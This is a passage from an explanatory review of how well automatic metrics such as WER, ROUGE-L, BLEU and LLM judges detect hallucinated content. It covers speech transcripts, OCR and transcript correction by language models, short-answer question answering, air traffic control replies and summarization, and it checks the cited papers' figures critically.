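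The two hallucinations that the program missed were court rulings that don't exist. Their numbers and years appeared in the judgment, but the model named the wrong court. As with the 20 kg of potatoes, the model had made a false statement entirely from parts of the source.

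## Does a low word error rate rule out invented content in transcripts?

Word error rate (WER) is most likely to work as a measure of hallucination in speech transcription. Two careful people who transcribe the same recording write nearly the same words, so most differences from the reference are mistakes. But WER counts misheard, missing and invented words the same way.

WER is undefined when nobody speaks, because the correct transcript is empty and the formula divides by zero. Any text in the output is then invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3, a widely used speech recognizer, produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. The text was often a subtitle-style phrase or a note that people were applauding.

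### Counting hallucinated transcripts

In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 speech models on recordings ranging from audiobooks to air traffic control. They introduced the hallucination error rate (HER), the share of transcripts that contain a hallucination. A transcript counts once, whether it has one invented word or an invented paragraph.

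An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, compared each transcript with the reference and classified it as hallucination, other error or no error. The prompt defines hallucination as content that the reference doesn't support, including serious changes of meaning. Misheard words and meaningless repetition count as other errors. "Miller made her" for "millimeter" is therefore not a hallucination, although a misheard dose would contradict the source just as an invented one does.

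To check the judge, GPT-4o mini, Atwany and colleagues had two people label each of 500 transcripts. Agreement was 0.71 between the two people and 0.60 between GPT-4o mini and a person. Atwany and colleagues describe these scores as raw agreement, meaning the share of identical labels. The scores are probably corrected for chance, because the one for people and an older rule-based method is 0.00 even though the paper includes an example on which the two agree.

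A bigger limitation is that all 500 transcripts had a WER above 60%. The check shows that the judge is reasonably good at telling hallucinations from other errors in very bad transcripts, but it provides no evidence about nearly correct ones, which matter most for deciding whether a low WER rules out invented content.

### Similar error rates, different hallucination rates

Better models often have both a lower WER and a lower HER. Whisper large-v3 scored lower on both than the smallest Whisper model on all 13 datasets in the main results. For other pairs of models, the two measures give conflicting results, and the gap is sometimes large. The last column below uses a second set of rates from the paper, which apparently came from a prompt with five classes instead of three.

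| Recordings | Model | WER | HER | HER, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meetings | Whisper large-v2 | 24.1% | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| meetings | Distil-Whisper small | 24.2% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| YouTube conversations | Whisper large-v3 | 15.5% | 7.9% | 13.4% |
| YouTube conversations | HuBERT large | 21.3% | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| accented speech | SeamlessM4T large | 19.2% | 21.4% | 19.2% |
| accented speech | HuBERT large | 23.4% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
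| air traffic control | SeamlessM4T medium | 52.7% | 50.7% | 40.9% |
| air traffic control | Whisper large-v3 | 65.3% | 17.6% | 13.1% |

On the meetings, one pair of models has nearly the same WER, but one model's HER is twice the other's, though the gap is smaller with the second set of labels. In the other three pairs, the model with the lower WER hallucinated more. HuBERT is a type of model that stays close to the sounds and has no separate component for producing fluent text. Atwany and colleagues found that such models had the fewest hallucinations relative to their WER, and most of HuBERT's other errors were misheard words.

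In the air traffic results, legitimate variation can also produce a high WER. A controller's instruction to "lufthansa four three nine three" became "Lufthansa 4393", and the flight level "two seven zero" became "270". The transcript had a WER of 75%, but the judge found no error in it.

The relationship between the two rates can change even for a single model. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 32.4% on smartphone recordings made at home and 33.3% on recordings with noise designed to mislead speech recognizers. Its HER was 15.8% on the first and 49.8% on the second. The share of hallucinated transcripts roughly tripled while the WER rose by about one percentage point, so a developer could not have predicted the increase from the WER alone.

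The differences are smaller in absolute terms when WER is low. In every combination of model and dataset with a WER below 5%, HER was at most 3.6%. That is somewhat reassuring for a collection of transcripts as a whole, but at 3.6%, about one transcript in 28 still contains hallucinated content.

### Four groups of errors

Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, took a different approach. Their benchmark, SHALLOW, doesn't count hallucinations. It gives each transcript four scores for different kinds of departure from the reference:

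- Lexical fabrication combines the shares of inserted, substituted and deleted words, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A transcript gets the maximum score if the inserted share reaches 1, unless the insertions are fillers such as "um".
- Phonetic fabrication measures how different the two texts sound, after a program has converted the words into codes for their pronunciation.
- Morphological error covers grammar, spelling and punctuation mistakes, along with changes in sentence structure.
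- Semantic error estimates how far the meaning has shifted. It uses language models that compare words, phrases and whole sentences, including one trained to recognize contradictions.

The lexical score uses the same three counts as WER, so it adds little. Koudounas and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 1,050 pairs of sentences, each with a correct version and a faulty version containing a chosen type of error. On these pairs, the rank correlation with WER was 0.98 for the lexical score and 0.15 for the semantic score. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two scores put everything in the same order.) The semantic score's correlation is low partly because some pairs were built to have a high WER but the same meaning.

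They then tested 12 speech models on 10 datasets. The paper describes the following figures as rank correlations with WER over all model-dataset combinations with a WER below a given limit.

| Score | WER below 10% | below 30% | below 50% | below 70% | below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Phonetic | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Morphological | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
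| Semantic | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.22 |

Koudounas and colleagues conclude that WER is a reasonable proxy for all four kinds of error when recognition is good, but stops tracking grammar and meaning when recognition is poor.

The right-hand side of the table is hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed results. Only 10 of the 120 combinations have a WER above 50%, and all 10 are among the 40 with the most semantic error. Adding them to the other 110 should raise the correlation for meaning, so it can't turn 0.65 into −0.22. The correlations were probably computed in some other way, perhaps within separate bands of WER. In the averages for the 12 models, WER and semantic error have a rank correlation of 0.85, even with one model whose WER is nearly 100%. The claim that WER is a poor guide to meaning in bad transcripts may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

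### Averages and single transcripts

Atwany and colleagues warn that a low WER may conceal dangerous hallucinations, whereas Koudounas and colleagues find that WER and semantic error are correlated when WER is low. Despite the apparent disagreement, they can both be right, because the correlation describes averages over many recordings and the warning applies to single transcripts.

Average scores on different error measures tend to rise and fall together because hard recordings cause more errors of every kind. A recording of a noisy dinner party leads to more misheard words, broken grammar and changes of meaning than an audiobook. This correlation is little help in telling which of two transcripts of the same audiobook contains a dangerous mistake.

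Suppose a model transcribes 1,000 sentences of 15 words each with a WER of 3%, or 450 word errors. In four of the sentences, the only error is a missing "not". Without those four errors the WER would be 2.97%, so no one could detect them from the average. Each affected sentence has a WER of only 1/15, or 6.7%.

Koudounas and colleagues give real examples from medical recordings that Microsoft's Phi-4 model transcribed. The lexical and semantic scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is worse.

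| Reference | Output | WER | Lexical | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i can not rotate my neck | i can rotate my neck | 17% | 3.3 | 60.8 |
| i feel like the room is spinning | i feel like the room is empty | 14% | 4.3 | 56.8 |
| the ulna remains relatively stationary | the owner remains relatively stationary | 20% | 6.0 | 37.6 |
| i feel lightheaded | i feel light headed | 67% | 22.5 | 8.5 |

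The harmless split of "lightheaded" has by far the highest WER. The lexical fabrication score has the same flaw, and it also gives its best score to the sentence that reverses the patient's symptom, because it treats a deletion as the least serious edit. The semantic score ranks these four cases correctly.

These sentences support the warning about low WER better than most of the evidence Atwany and colleagues present. Their printed examples of hallucination all have a WER of at least 100%, and nobody checked their judge on transcripts with few errors.

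A direct test is to have people mark the hallucinations in ordinary transcripts, then check whether WER identifies them. *HALAS* (2026) provides these annotations for transcripts from several modern speech recognizers. Earlier tests of detection methods had used recordings without speech or with artificially damaged speech. *HALAS* tested several proxy scores and newer detection methods on natural speech and found that hallucinations were still difficult to detect. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) uses the same annotations to look for signs of hallucination inside Whisper, an approach that would not need a reference transcript.

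### A model trained on wrong transcripts

Frieske and Shi argued in 2024 that models with similar WERs can differ in how readily they hallucinate. They trained one model on 360 hours of audiobooks and four others on the same data plus about 8% more recordings with the wrong transcripts. For one of the four, each added recording was paired with a different, unrelated sentence. That model's WER averaged 13.9% over four test sets, compared with 11.4% for the model trained without bad data.

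Frieske and Shi then added one second of random noise to the beginning of the test recordings. The model trained on unrelated sentences hallucinated more often, while the clean model's errors hardly changed. Most of the hallucinations weren't copies of training sentences, so the model seems to have learned a general tendency to output things that nobody said.

One of these WERs is about a fifth higher than the other, so calling them "similar" is generous. Frieske and Shi also saw clear patterns only after they doubled the share of wrong transcripts to 16%, but the WERs they published are for 8%. The experiment is a useful demonstration, but it isn't a clean comparison of two models with equal WERs.

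Average WER can miss even completely invented transcripts, partly because they can be rare. With 8% bad data, hallucinations made up only 1% to 2% of the test transcripts for most of the models. If 1% of transcripts are entirely wrong and about as long as the rest, they add roughly one percentage point to WER, an increase that a slightly noisier microphone could also cause.

However, their method couldn't have found the missing "not", because it counts a transcript as a hallucination only if its WER is above 30%, its meaning is far from the reference and its wording is fluent.

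### Language models that correct transcripts

A language model that corrects a speech recognizer's mistakes turns text into text, usually without hearing the recording.

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, first gave language models a plain instruction to correct a transcript and return only the result. They catalogued what went wrong:

- The model answered the text instead of correcting it. Given "where is the nist hotel", it apologized that it couldn't answer the question.
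- It put an introduction such as "This answer is:" before the transcript.
- It continued the text. One sentence ended just before a quotation, so the model made up the quotation.
- It returned nothing, or repeated a word over and over.
- It corrected grammar that it should have left alone.
- It replaced a wrong word with another wrong word.

Fang, Cheng and colleagues count a blank output, an introduction and a made-up quotation as hallucinations. A made-up quotation is clearly added content, but a blank output is an omission, and an introduction is more of a format error.

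The last item is the hardest for WER to detect. A recognizer had written "to their hask capacity", and the model changed "hask" to "task". Each word counts as one substitution, so WER stayed the same. But the change made the transcript more misleading, because a reader can see that "hask" is a mistake and may check the recording, whereas "task" looks like something the speaker said.

To reduce such errors, Fang, Cheng and colleagues built a three-stage process. The model first checks whether a sentence contains an error. If so, it locates the suspect word, uses its pronunciation to list similar-sounding words and picks one, repeating this until it is confident. Finally, it checks that the answer has the right format and that it completed every reasoning step. If either check fails, the original sentence stays.

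The table gives results for DeepSeek-V2 on Mandarin speech. Character error rate is the WER formula applied to characters.

| Process | Insertions | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| no correction | 0.12% | 5.06% |
| plain instruction | 38.76% | 53.10% |
| with error detection | 2.10% | 8.19% |
| with reasoning steps | 0.68% | 7.05% |
| with repeated attempts | 0.27% | 4.89% |
| with final verification | 0.20% | 4.69% |

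With a plain instruction, the output had about ten times as many errors as the uncorrected transcript, mostly because of added text. Anyone who looked at the error rate would notice a jump that large. The final verification lowered the rate slightly, from 4.89% to 4.69%, but did not compare the text with the recording.

The complete process reduced total errors by 7%, but insertions rose from 0.12% to 0.20% and deletions from 0.29% to 0.49%. A drop in substitutions more than offset both increases. The same thing happened with GPT-4o on English audiobooks. In all eight comparisons, WER fell but insertions rose. Fang, Cheng and colleagues attribute the extra insertions and deletions mainly to hallucination. This is plausible, although an insertion can also come from splitting a word in two.

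The final process changed 1,568 of the Mandarin sentences. It corrected 383 faulty sentences and introduced errors into 98 correct ones, roughly one for every four it corrected. Someone who saw only the lower error rate wouldn't know about these new errors.

### Correcting scanned newspapers

Correcting the output of software that reads scanned pages is the same kind of task as correcting a speech recognizer's output, although the two make different mistakes. Koynov and Doan (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of LLMs as Post-OCR Correctors*, tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B on historical English and German texts without giving either model the scanned images.

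GPT-4o mini reduced WER on nineteenth-century British newspapers from 18.6% to 4.4%, and Llama reduced it to 4.6%. But both models raised WER on a German collection that covers four centuries, from 27.3% to more than 36%.

Koynov and Doan also measured how much each model changed. Their character change rate is a character error rate with the scanned text in place of the human reference, so it compares the output with its source. On the newspapers, the results were:

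| Model | Character errors before | Character errors after | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.25% | 3.06% | 6.21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.25% | 3.78% | 7.17% |

One edit can remove at most one error. GPT-4o mini removed about 4.2 percentage points of errors with 6.2 points of changes, so at least 2 points of its changes brought the text no closer to the reference. The minimum for Llama is about 3.7 points. Some of these changes may be harmless, but they are the ones to check for new mistakes.

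The most useful sign of invention was a long run of inserted characters. A correction usually replaces a few damaged letters, so a model that inserts a whole phrase is probably making something up. Llama inserted runs of at least six characters 0.26 times per newspaper page, compared with 0.09 times for GPT-4o mini, although their WERs differed by only 0.2 percentage points. On one German dataset, Llama averaged 1.55 such runs per page, with a mean length of 87 characters.

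Given one badly damaged newspaper passage, GPT-4o mini recovered part of the text and left some of the rest illegible, while Llama inserted two fluent sentences about a Mr. Miller, whose name appears nowhere in the scanned text. A program can find insertions this long without a reference and restore the original characters. But a low length limit also removes good corrections, while a high one lets short inventions through, and the program would miss a changed digit.

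Training on human references cut GPT-4o mini's character error rate on the English newspapers from 6.6% to 2.3%. On the mixed German collection, the trained model invented entire paragraphs, and its character error rate rose from 15.7% to 37.3%. Koynov and Doan point out that the references contain words no one could recover from the damaged text alone. Training on these references therefore encourages the model to guess, as training on the informal notes in Madde's radiology study could.

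### Which transcript people prefer

Another way to test WER is to compare it with people's preferences between transcripts. In *HATS*, Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues (2023) asked 143 people to choose the better of two faulty French transcripts. According to *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026), the dataset has 900 references, each with two transcripts and votes from at least five people.

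*Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses these votes to compare WER with language models given the same choice. The first column of results covers only cases where everyone agreed.

| Method | Agreement, unanimous cases | Agreement, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 49% |
| character error rate | 77% | 60% |
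| best score based on sentence meaning | 90% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 79% |

Ties account for much of WER's poor result. Both transcripts had the same WER in 23% of the unanimous cases, and the wrong one scored better in only about 14%. If a coin toss decided the ties, WER would agree with people about 75% of the time. The best language models agreed with people much more often than that, though the smallest model tested did so only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

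The prompt for the language models includes an example of how the two approaches differ. In English translation, the reference is "it's to him self", and the options are "are to him self" and "it's uh to him-self". WER favors the first, which has one error against the four-word reference, while the second has three. The worked answer is the second option, on the grounds that it keeps the meaning and the added "uh" can be tolerated.

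These percentages measure perceived quality, not hallucination. The participants compared each pair with a written reference and picked the better transcript, but they didn't mark invented content. Both transcripts in a pair might contain some, or neither might. A person might reasonably prefer a readable transcript with one invented word to one with no invented words that is too garbled to understand.

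## Does ROUGE-L agree with human judgement?

Researchers have tested ROUGE-L as a hallucination measure most directly in question answering. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) put about 11,600 questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The questions came from three datasets: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (longer questions). The models answered from memory and were told to be as brief as possible. They answered once without examples (zero-shot) and once with five example answers (few-shot).

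Following earlier work, Janiak and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L F-score against the reference answer was below 0.3. They also had an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, compare each answer with the reference and classify it as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They counted refusals as hallucinations, although refusals contain no made-up information.

### Two hundred answers rated by people

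Three people then rated 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. In the table, precision is the share of a method's hallucination labels that the raters confirmed, and recall is the share of the raters' hallucinations that the method found. (These describe the labels and are separate from the precision and recall inside the ROUGE-L formula.)

| Method | Labelled hallucinated | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
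|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 167 | 100 | 3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91 | 24 | 3 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Janiak and colleagues published only the last three columns, but the counts can be worked out from them because only one set of whole numbers for 200 answers gives these rates. In that set, the raters considered 70 answers hallucinated. The counts also show that "agreement" means Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. ROUGE-L matched the raters' labels for 97 of the 200 answers, and the judge matched them for 173.

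ROUGE-L missed no more hallucinations than the judge did, but 100 of its 167 labels were false alarms. The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* correctly describes this as high recall and extremely low precision. But later Janiak and colleagues write that ROUGE fails to capture many critical errors "despite its high precision", which contradicts their own results. The preprint has this mistake in two paragraphs, and the published version corrects only one.

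The precision of 0.401 isn't an estimate for ordinary answers either, because Janiak and colleagues built the sample around cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. Probably about half of the 200 cases were disagreements, since the counts are consistent with any number between 76 and 130. Their appendix could be read as saying that all 200 were, but then exactly one of the two methods would have found each hallucination, and the two recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.914.

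Choosing answers this way makes the weaker method look worse than it usually is. It also changed the proportion of hallucinated answers. The raters considered 35% of the sample hallucinated, but the judge rejected more than 60% of all Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. A method that labels nearly everything a hallucination has higher precision when more of the answers are hallucinated. Measured against the judge's labels on all the answers, ROUGE-L's average precision was between 0.63 and 0.87, depending on the model and the prompt. The judge makes mistakes too, so these figures are approximate, but they are probably closer to the precision a user of the 0.3 cut-off would get.

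### How length turns correct answers into hallucinations

Janiak and colleagues found that the most common error was to reject a correct answer for being too long. The size of this effect follows from the formula. Suppose the reference has r words, and an answer of n words contains all of them in the right order. The longest common subsequence then has r words, so

$$F = \frac{2r}{r+n}, \qquad F < 0.3 \iff n > \frac{1.7}{0.3}\,r \approx 5.7\,r$$

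If the reference is a single word, a correct answer of six or more words counts as a hallucination. One question was when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference was "1813". The answer gave that year in a twelve-word sentence that also named Jane Austen, so it scored 2/13 = 0.154.

Mistral often wrote full sentences when it had no examples to follow. On NQ-Open, only 7.8% of its zero-shot answers passed the cut-off, while the judge accepted 39.0%. With five short example answers to follow, the gap narrowed, as 20.9% passed the cut-off and the judge accepted 35.8%. For Llama with examples, the two figures were almost equal, at 28.1% and 29.2%, but the two methods may not have accepted the same answers.

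Two of the other errors are unrelated to length. The answer "elevation" scored 0 on a question about what a topographic map shows, because the reference was "relief". On a question about the number of episodes in a season of a television series, "23 episodes" scored 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", well above the cut-off.

### The effect on hallucination detectors

Janiak and colleagues were mainly interested in detectors, programs that estimate whether an answer is hallucinated without seeing a reference. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are hallucinated, and many have used the ROUGE-L cut-off to decide.

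The test measures AUROC, the same area under the curve that Chang and colleagues used for word overlap. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows some zero-shot results with each set of labels.

| Detector | Mistral on NQ-Open, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral on NQ-Open, judge labels | Llama on TriviaQA, ROUGE-L labels | Llama on TriviaQA, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
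| semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, semantic entropy measures how much several answers to one question differ in meaning, and eRank measures how varied the model's internal representations are.

Janiak and colleagues say in their abstract that some detectors' performance drops by up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where AUROC fell by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584. They divided the drop by the lower number. Most readers would expect them to divide it by the starting value, which gives 31.5%. Neither percentage accounts for the 0.5 that guessing would score. The detector's advantage over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

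This was the worst case. Llama's results changed much less, and three of the six detectors did slightly better with the judge's labels when averaged over the three datasets.

The last row of the table explains much of the drop. For Mistral on NQ-Open, answer length predicted the ROUGE-L label better than any detector did. A detector that mostly responds to length will therefore appear to perform very well when the labels come from ROUGE-L.

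Janiak and colleagues demonstrated this by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no new claims. AUROC measured with ROUGE-L labels went up every time:

| Dataset | Original answers | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

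The caption describes this as a way to manipulate ROUGE scores, but the numbers are AUROC values for a detector, which appears to be perplexity. Repeating a correct answer lowers its ROUGE-L score. A correct four-word answer to a question with a one-word reference scores 0.4, and the same answer written twice scores 0.222, which is low enough for it to be labelled a hallucination. Repetition probably raised the detector's AUROC by making both the labels and the detector's scores depend more on length. The detector did not get any better at finding false answers.

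However, longer answers also tend to contain more errors. The judge accepted 69.7% of answers when the prompt asked for brief ones and 60.4% when it asked for detailed ones. A score that penalizes length will therefore catch some real hallucinations just because the answers are long.

### ROUGE-L against other automatic scores

Janiak and colleagues also tested BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval against the judge's labels. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in an output also occur in the reference. SummaC uses a model trained to recognize whether one text follows from another, and UniEval is a trained evaluator, used here for factual consistency. The table gives each score's AUROC, averaged over the three datasets.

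| Score | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.933 | 0.706 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |

ROUGE-L came first in three of the four columns and a close second in the other, which is surprising given that the paper sets out to criticize it. This suggests that ROUGE-L ranks short answers fairly well and that the fixed cut-off causes much of its disagreement with human judgement. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so ROUGE-L can rank answers decently even if its cut-off accepts every correct answer of up to five words and rejects the longer ones.

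The more sophisticated scores aren't reliably better on other data either. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared several hallucination metrics with human labels on six datasets. Only GPT-4 agreed with the labels consistently, and UniEval's consistency score did about as well as chance or worse on all six.

### From short answers to converted text

The length effect mostly disappears in format conversion, because the output and the reference have similar lengths. A model that adds a ten-word introduction to a perfect 200-word recipe scores 400/410 = 0.976. The output would have to be more than 5.7 times as long as the reference for length alone to bring the score below 0.3.

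The 0.3 cut-off, by contrast, would raise no false alarms on the six recipe outputs, but it would miss both hallucinations, the extra kilogram of potatoes in B and the added salt in D. All six outputs score above 0.3, and the lowest, F, scores 0.471 with tokens split at spaces. If the two texts have the same length, a score below 0.3 means that more than 70% of the words don't match.

A higher cut-off wouldn't solve this, because B has the same score as the harmless output A. An error in a short answer usually replaces most of the words, so the answer shares few words with the reference, but an error in a conversion may replace one word in two hundred, which leaves a score of 0.995. Among Janiak and colleagues' examples, the "23 episodes" answer is the most similar to such a conversion error, since it keeps the form of the reference and gets the number wrong.

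ROUGE-L still tends to reject correct outputs when a conversion task leaves the wording open. A cut-off of 0.3 would label most of the radiology assessments in Madde's study as hallucinated, even if every one was medically correct.

Janiak and colleagues' raters judged whether answers were correct. They did not check whether answers were faithful to a source text, because the models had none. This also limits how far the results apply to transformed text.

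### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers speak in a tightly prescribed form, so their messages are closer to structured text than most answers to questions. For *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) transcribed the radio exchange from a small plane's flight over San Francisco Bay. They then used nine language models to generate the controller's replies and compared each reply with what the real controller had said.

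They varied the instructions, tried adding a transcript of another flight as an example, and ran every combination three times, which produced 19,440 replies. GPT-5.5 scored 4,500 of them from 1 to 5 on each of seven criteria. This sample took the 25 replies closest to the real controller's from each combination of model and settings, so the scores cover only the models' best replies.

The judge gave high scores for form and low scores for substance. The last column below gives a rank correlation calculated from the study's averages for the nine models.

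| Criterion | Judge's average score | Correlation with ROUGE-L across models |
|---|---|---|
| correct use of the aircraft's callsign | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| conciseness | 4.1 | 0.78 |
| no invented details | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| operational correctness | 2.1 | 0.93 |

Across models, ROUGE-L followed correctness more closely than form. One reason is that nearly all the models used callsigns well, so there was little variation in form for any score to reflect. Another is that the models differed greatly in ability. The weakest, Mixtral, often wrote explanations instead of radio messages and came last on both ROUGE-L and correctness.

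The ranking was less useful among the three strongest models. GPT-5.4 had the best score of the three for correctness and for avoiding invented details, but the lowest ROUGE-L. A developer choosing among them by ROUGE-L would have picked Claude Sonnet 4.6. The differences were small, but developers usually have to choose between models that are all fairly good.

An expert also scored 180 of the judged replies. The expert was more lenient than the judge but agreed that callsigns were the strongest point (4.86 on average) and correctness the weakest (3.79). ROUGE-L agreed with both of them much better about models than about single replies:

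| Overall rating by | Correlation with ROUGE-L, nine models | Correlation with ROUGE-L, single replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| human expert | 0.81 | 0.34 |

The expert worked alone and could see the judge's scores while rating, so the expert's ratings are not fully independent and are probably closer to the judge's than they would otherwise have been. The correlations also cover only nine models, so they can change a lot if two models swap ranks.

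One exchange during the flight shows why the correlation for single replies is so low. The pilot told the tower that the plane would make a full stop, and the real controller replied with information about the traffic ahead. GPT-5.4 mini cleared the plane to land on runway 31, and the judge and the expert both gave this reply full marks. Gemma 2 told the plane, which was still in the air, to "taxi to the run-up via zulu", and both raters gave this reply the lowest score for safety. The unsafe reply has a ROUGE-L of 0.39, while the correct one has 0.34. Both share the callsign with the real message, but the unsafe reply also happens to share the words "to the".

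Two of the experiments changed the wording without improving the substance. Adding the example transcript raised ROUGE-L for eight of the nine models, by 0.016 on average, but had no clear effect on the judge's overall rating. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the example taught the models to sound like a controller but not which instruction to give.

In the other experiment, they replaced each model's earlier replies in the conversation with the real controller's words. The share of matching single words rose for all nine models, while the judge's score for avoiding invented details fell from 2.9 to 2.4. The real messages contained wind and air pressure readings, and the models began to make up such readings themselves. This is the study's most direct evidence that an output can match a reference's wording more closely while inventing more.

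Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend ROUGE-L for choosing between models, an LLM judge for screening replies, and human review where the two disagree. Using ROUGE-L to weed out poor models seems reasonable, but it gives little indication of whether a particular reply is safe, and the best average ROUGE-L in the study was only 0.31.

### Higher overlap and more invention

An older study, *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021), found the same conflict between overlap and faithfulness in models that turn tables into sentences. It used WikiBio, a dataset that pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with the first sentence of each article. The study measured overlap with BLEU, not ROUGE-L, but both scores rise when a text shares more wording with a reference.

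A program measured hallucination by checking the words of each sentence against the table. Sixteen people also rated sentences for 300 of the tables. The last column shows the share of these sentences that they considered entirely factual.

| Text | BLEU | Hallucinated words | Rated factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| hierarchical model | 45.14 | 10.10% | 55.0% |
| standard model | 41.77 | 4.20% | – |
| Rebuffel and colleagues' model | 41.56 | 1.43% | 76.6% |
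| model with unguided branches | 35.17 | 7.98% | – |
| standard model, filtered training text | 34.66 | 0.74% | 86.1% |
| references | – | 23.82% | 32.0% |

The model with the highest BLEU also had the highest hallucination rate. Rebuffel and colleagues trained their own model using the same program that measured this rate, so the automatic rate may favor their model. But the human ratings put the texts in the same order wherever both measurements exist.

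The bottom row explains most of this. Wikipedia's opening sentences often give facts that the fact box lacks, such as a birthday or a nationality. A model that learns to write like the references therefore learns to supply such facts, and some of its guesses match the references, which raises its BLEU score. For one scholar, whose table listed only a name, a birth date and three occupations, the hierarchical model added a post at the University of Texas at Austin.

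Overlap and invention didn't always rise together. The model with unguided branches had a low BLEU score and a high hallucination rate. The model with filtered training text avoided invention partly by writing less, and wrote only that the same scholar "is a professor". These models are long out of date, but a newer model would face the same incentive with references like those for Madde's informal notes.

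### Correlations in summarization

Summarization has the longest record of comparing ROUGE with human labels for faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues calculated rank correlations between automatic metrics and their annotators' hallucination labels for summaries of BBC articles. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.162 with faithfulness and 0.113 with factual truth. It therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the faithfulness ranks (0.162² ≈ 0.026). BERTScore did little better, at 0.190. The highest correlation with faithfulness, 0.431, came from an entailment model, which estimates whether the summary follows from the article and doesn't use the reference.

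*FFCI* (2020) reproduced the figures for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which count matching words and word pairs. When it compared the summaries with the source articles instead of the references, the correlation for ROUGE-1 fell from 0.199 to about zero, while for ROUGE-2 it rose from 0.161 to 0.221. Replacing the reference with the source is therefore not enough to make ROUGE agree with human judgement when a summary is much shorter than its article and uses different words.

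The correlation can be clearly higher on other texts than on the BBC summaries. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.399 between ROUGE-L and people's faithfulness ratings for summaries of conversations from the SAMSum dataset, or 0.374 when people gave yes-or-no answers. These are moderate correlations, and even 0.399 leaves about 84% of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

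The BBC data were an especially hard test because most of the references were unfaithful, but results from other news summaries are similar. *FEQA* (2020) found only a weak correlation with human judgement on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and warns that a high ROUGE score doesn't guarantee a faithful summary. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) tried one, five and ten references per article and found weak correlations with the qualities that people rated.

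Human-written references are no better a standard for newer models. In *References Matter* (2025), three raters typically scored summaries by language models higher than summaries by people, so moving closer to the human reference could make a summary worse. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 automatic scores on seven datasets with more than 1,500 summaries rated by people, including summaries of long legal and government documents. Overlap scores such as ROUGE correlated weakly or negatively with the ratings. However, the study focuses on evaluation without references, so its ROUGE results may describe overlap with the source documents.

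None of these coefficients applies directly to format conversion. A conversion allows less freedom in wording than a summary, so a difference from the reference should be more informative. But one invented amount changes a much smaller share of the text, which has the opposite effect. Only human labels on converted texts could show which effect is larger.

ROUGE-L was again somewhat better at ranking whole systems than at ranking single outputs. Maynez and colleagues had people check summaries from four models. The model with the highest ROUGE-L (31.27 out of 100) also had the largest share of faithful summaries (26.9%), but the model with the lowest ROUGE-L came second for faithfulness.

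Maynez and colleagues then used the entailment model to pick the best of the four models' summaries for each article. The share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, but ROUGE-L fell to 28.87. They still advise against dropping ROUGE altogether. A system could get a perfect entailment score by copying the first sentence of every article. Comparing its output with a reference would show how much it had left out.

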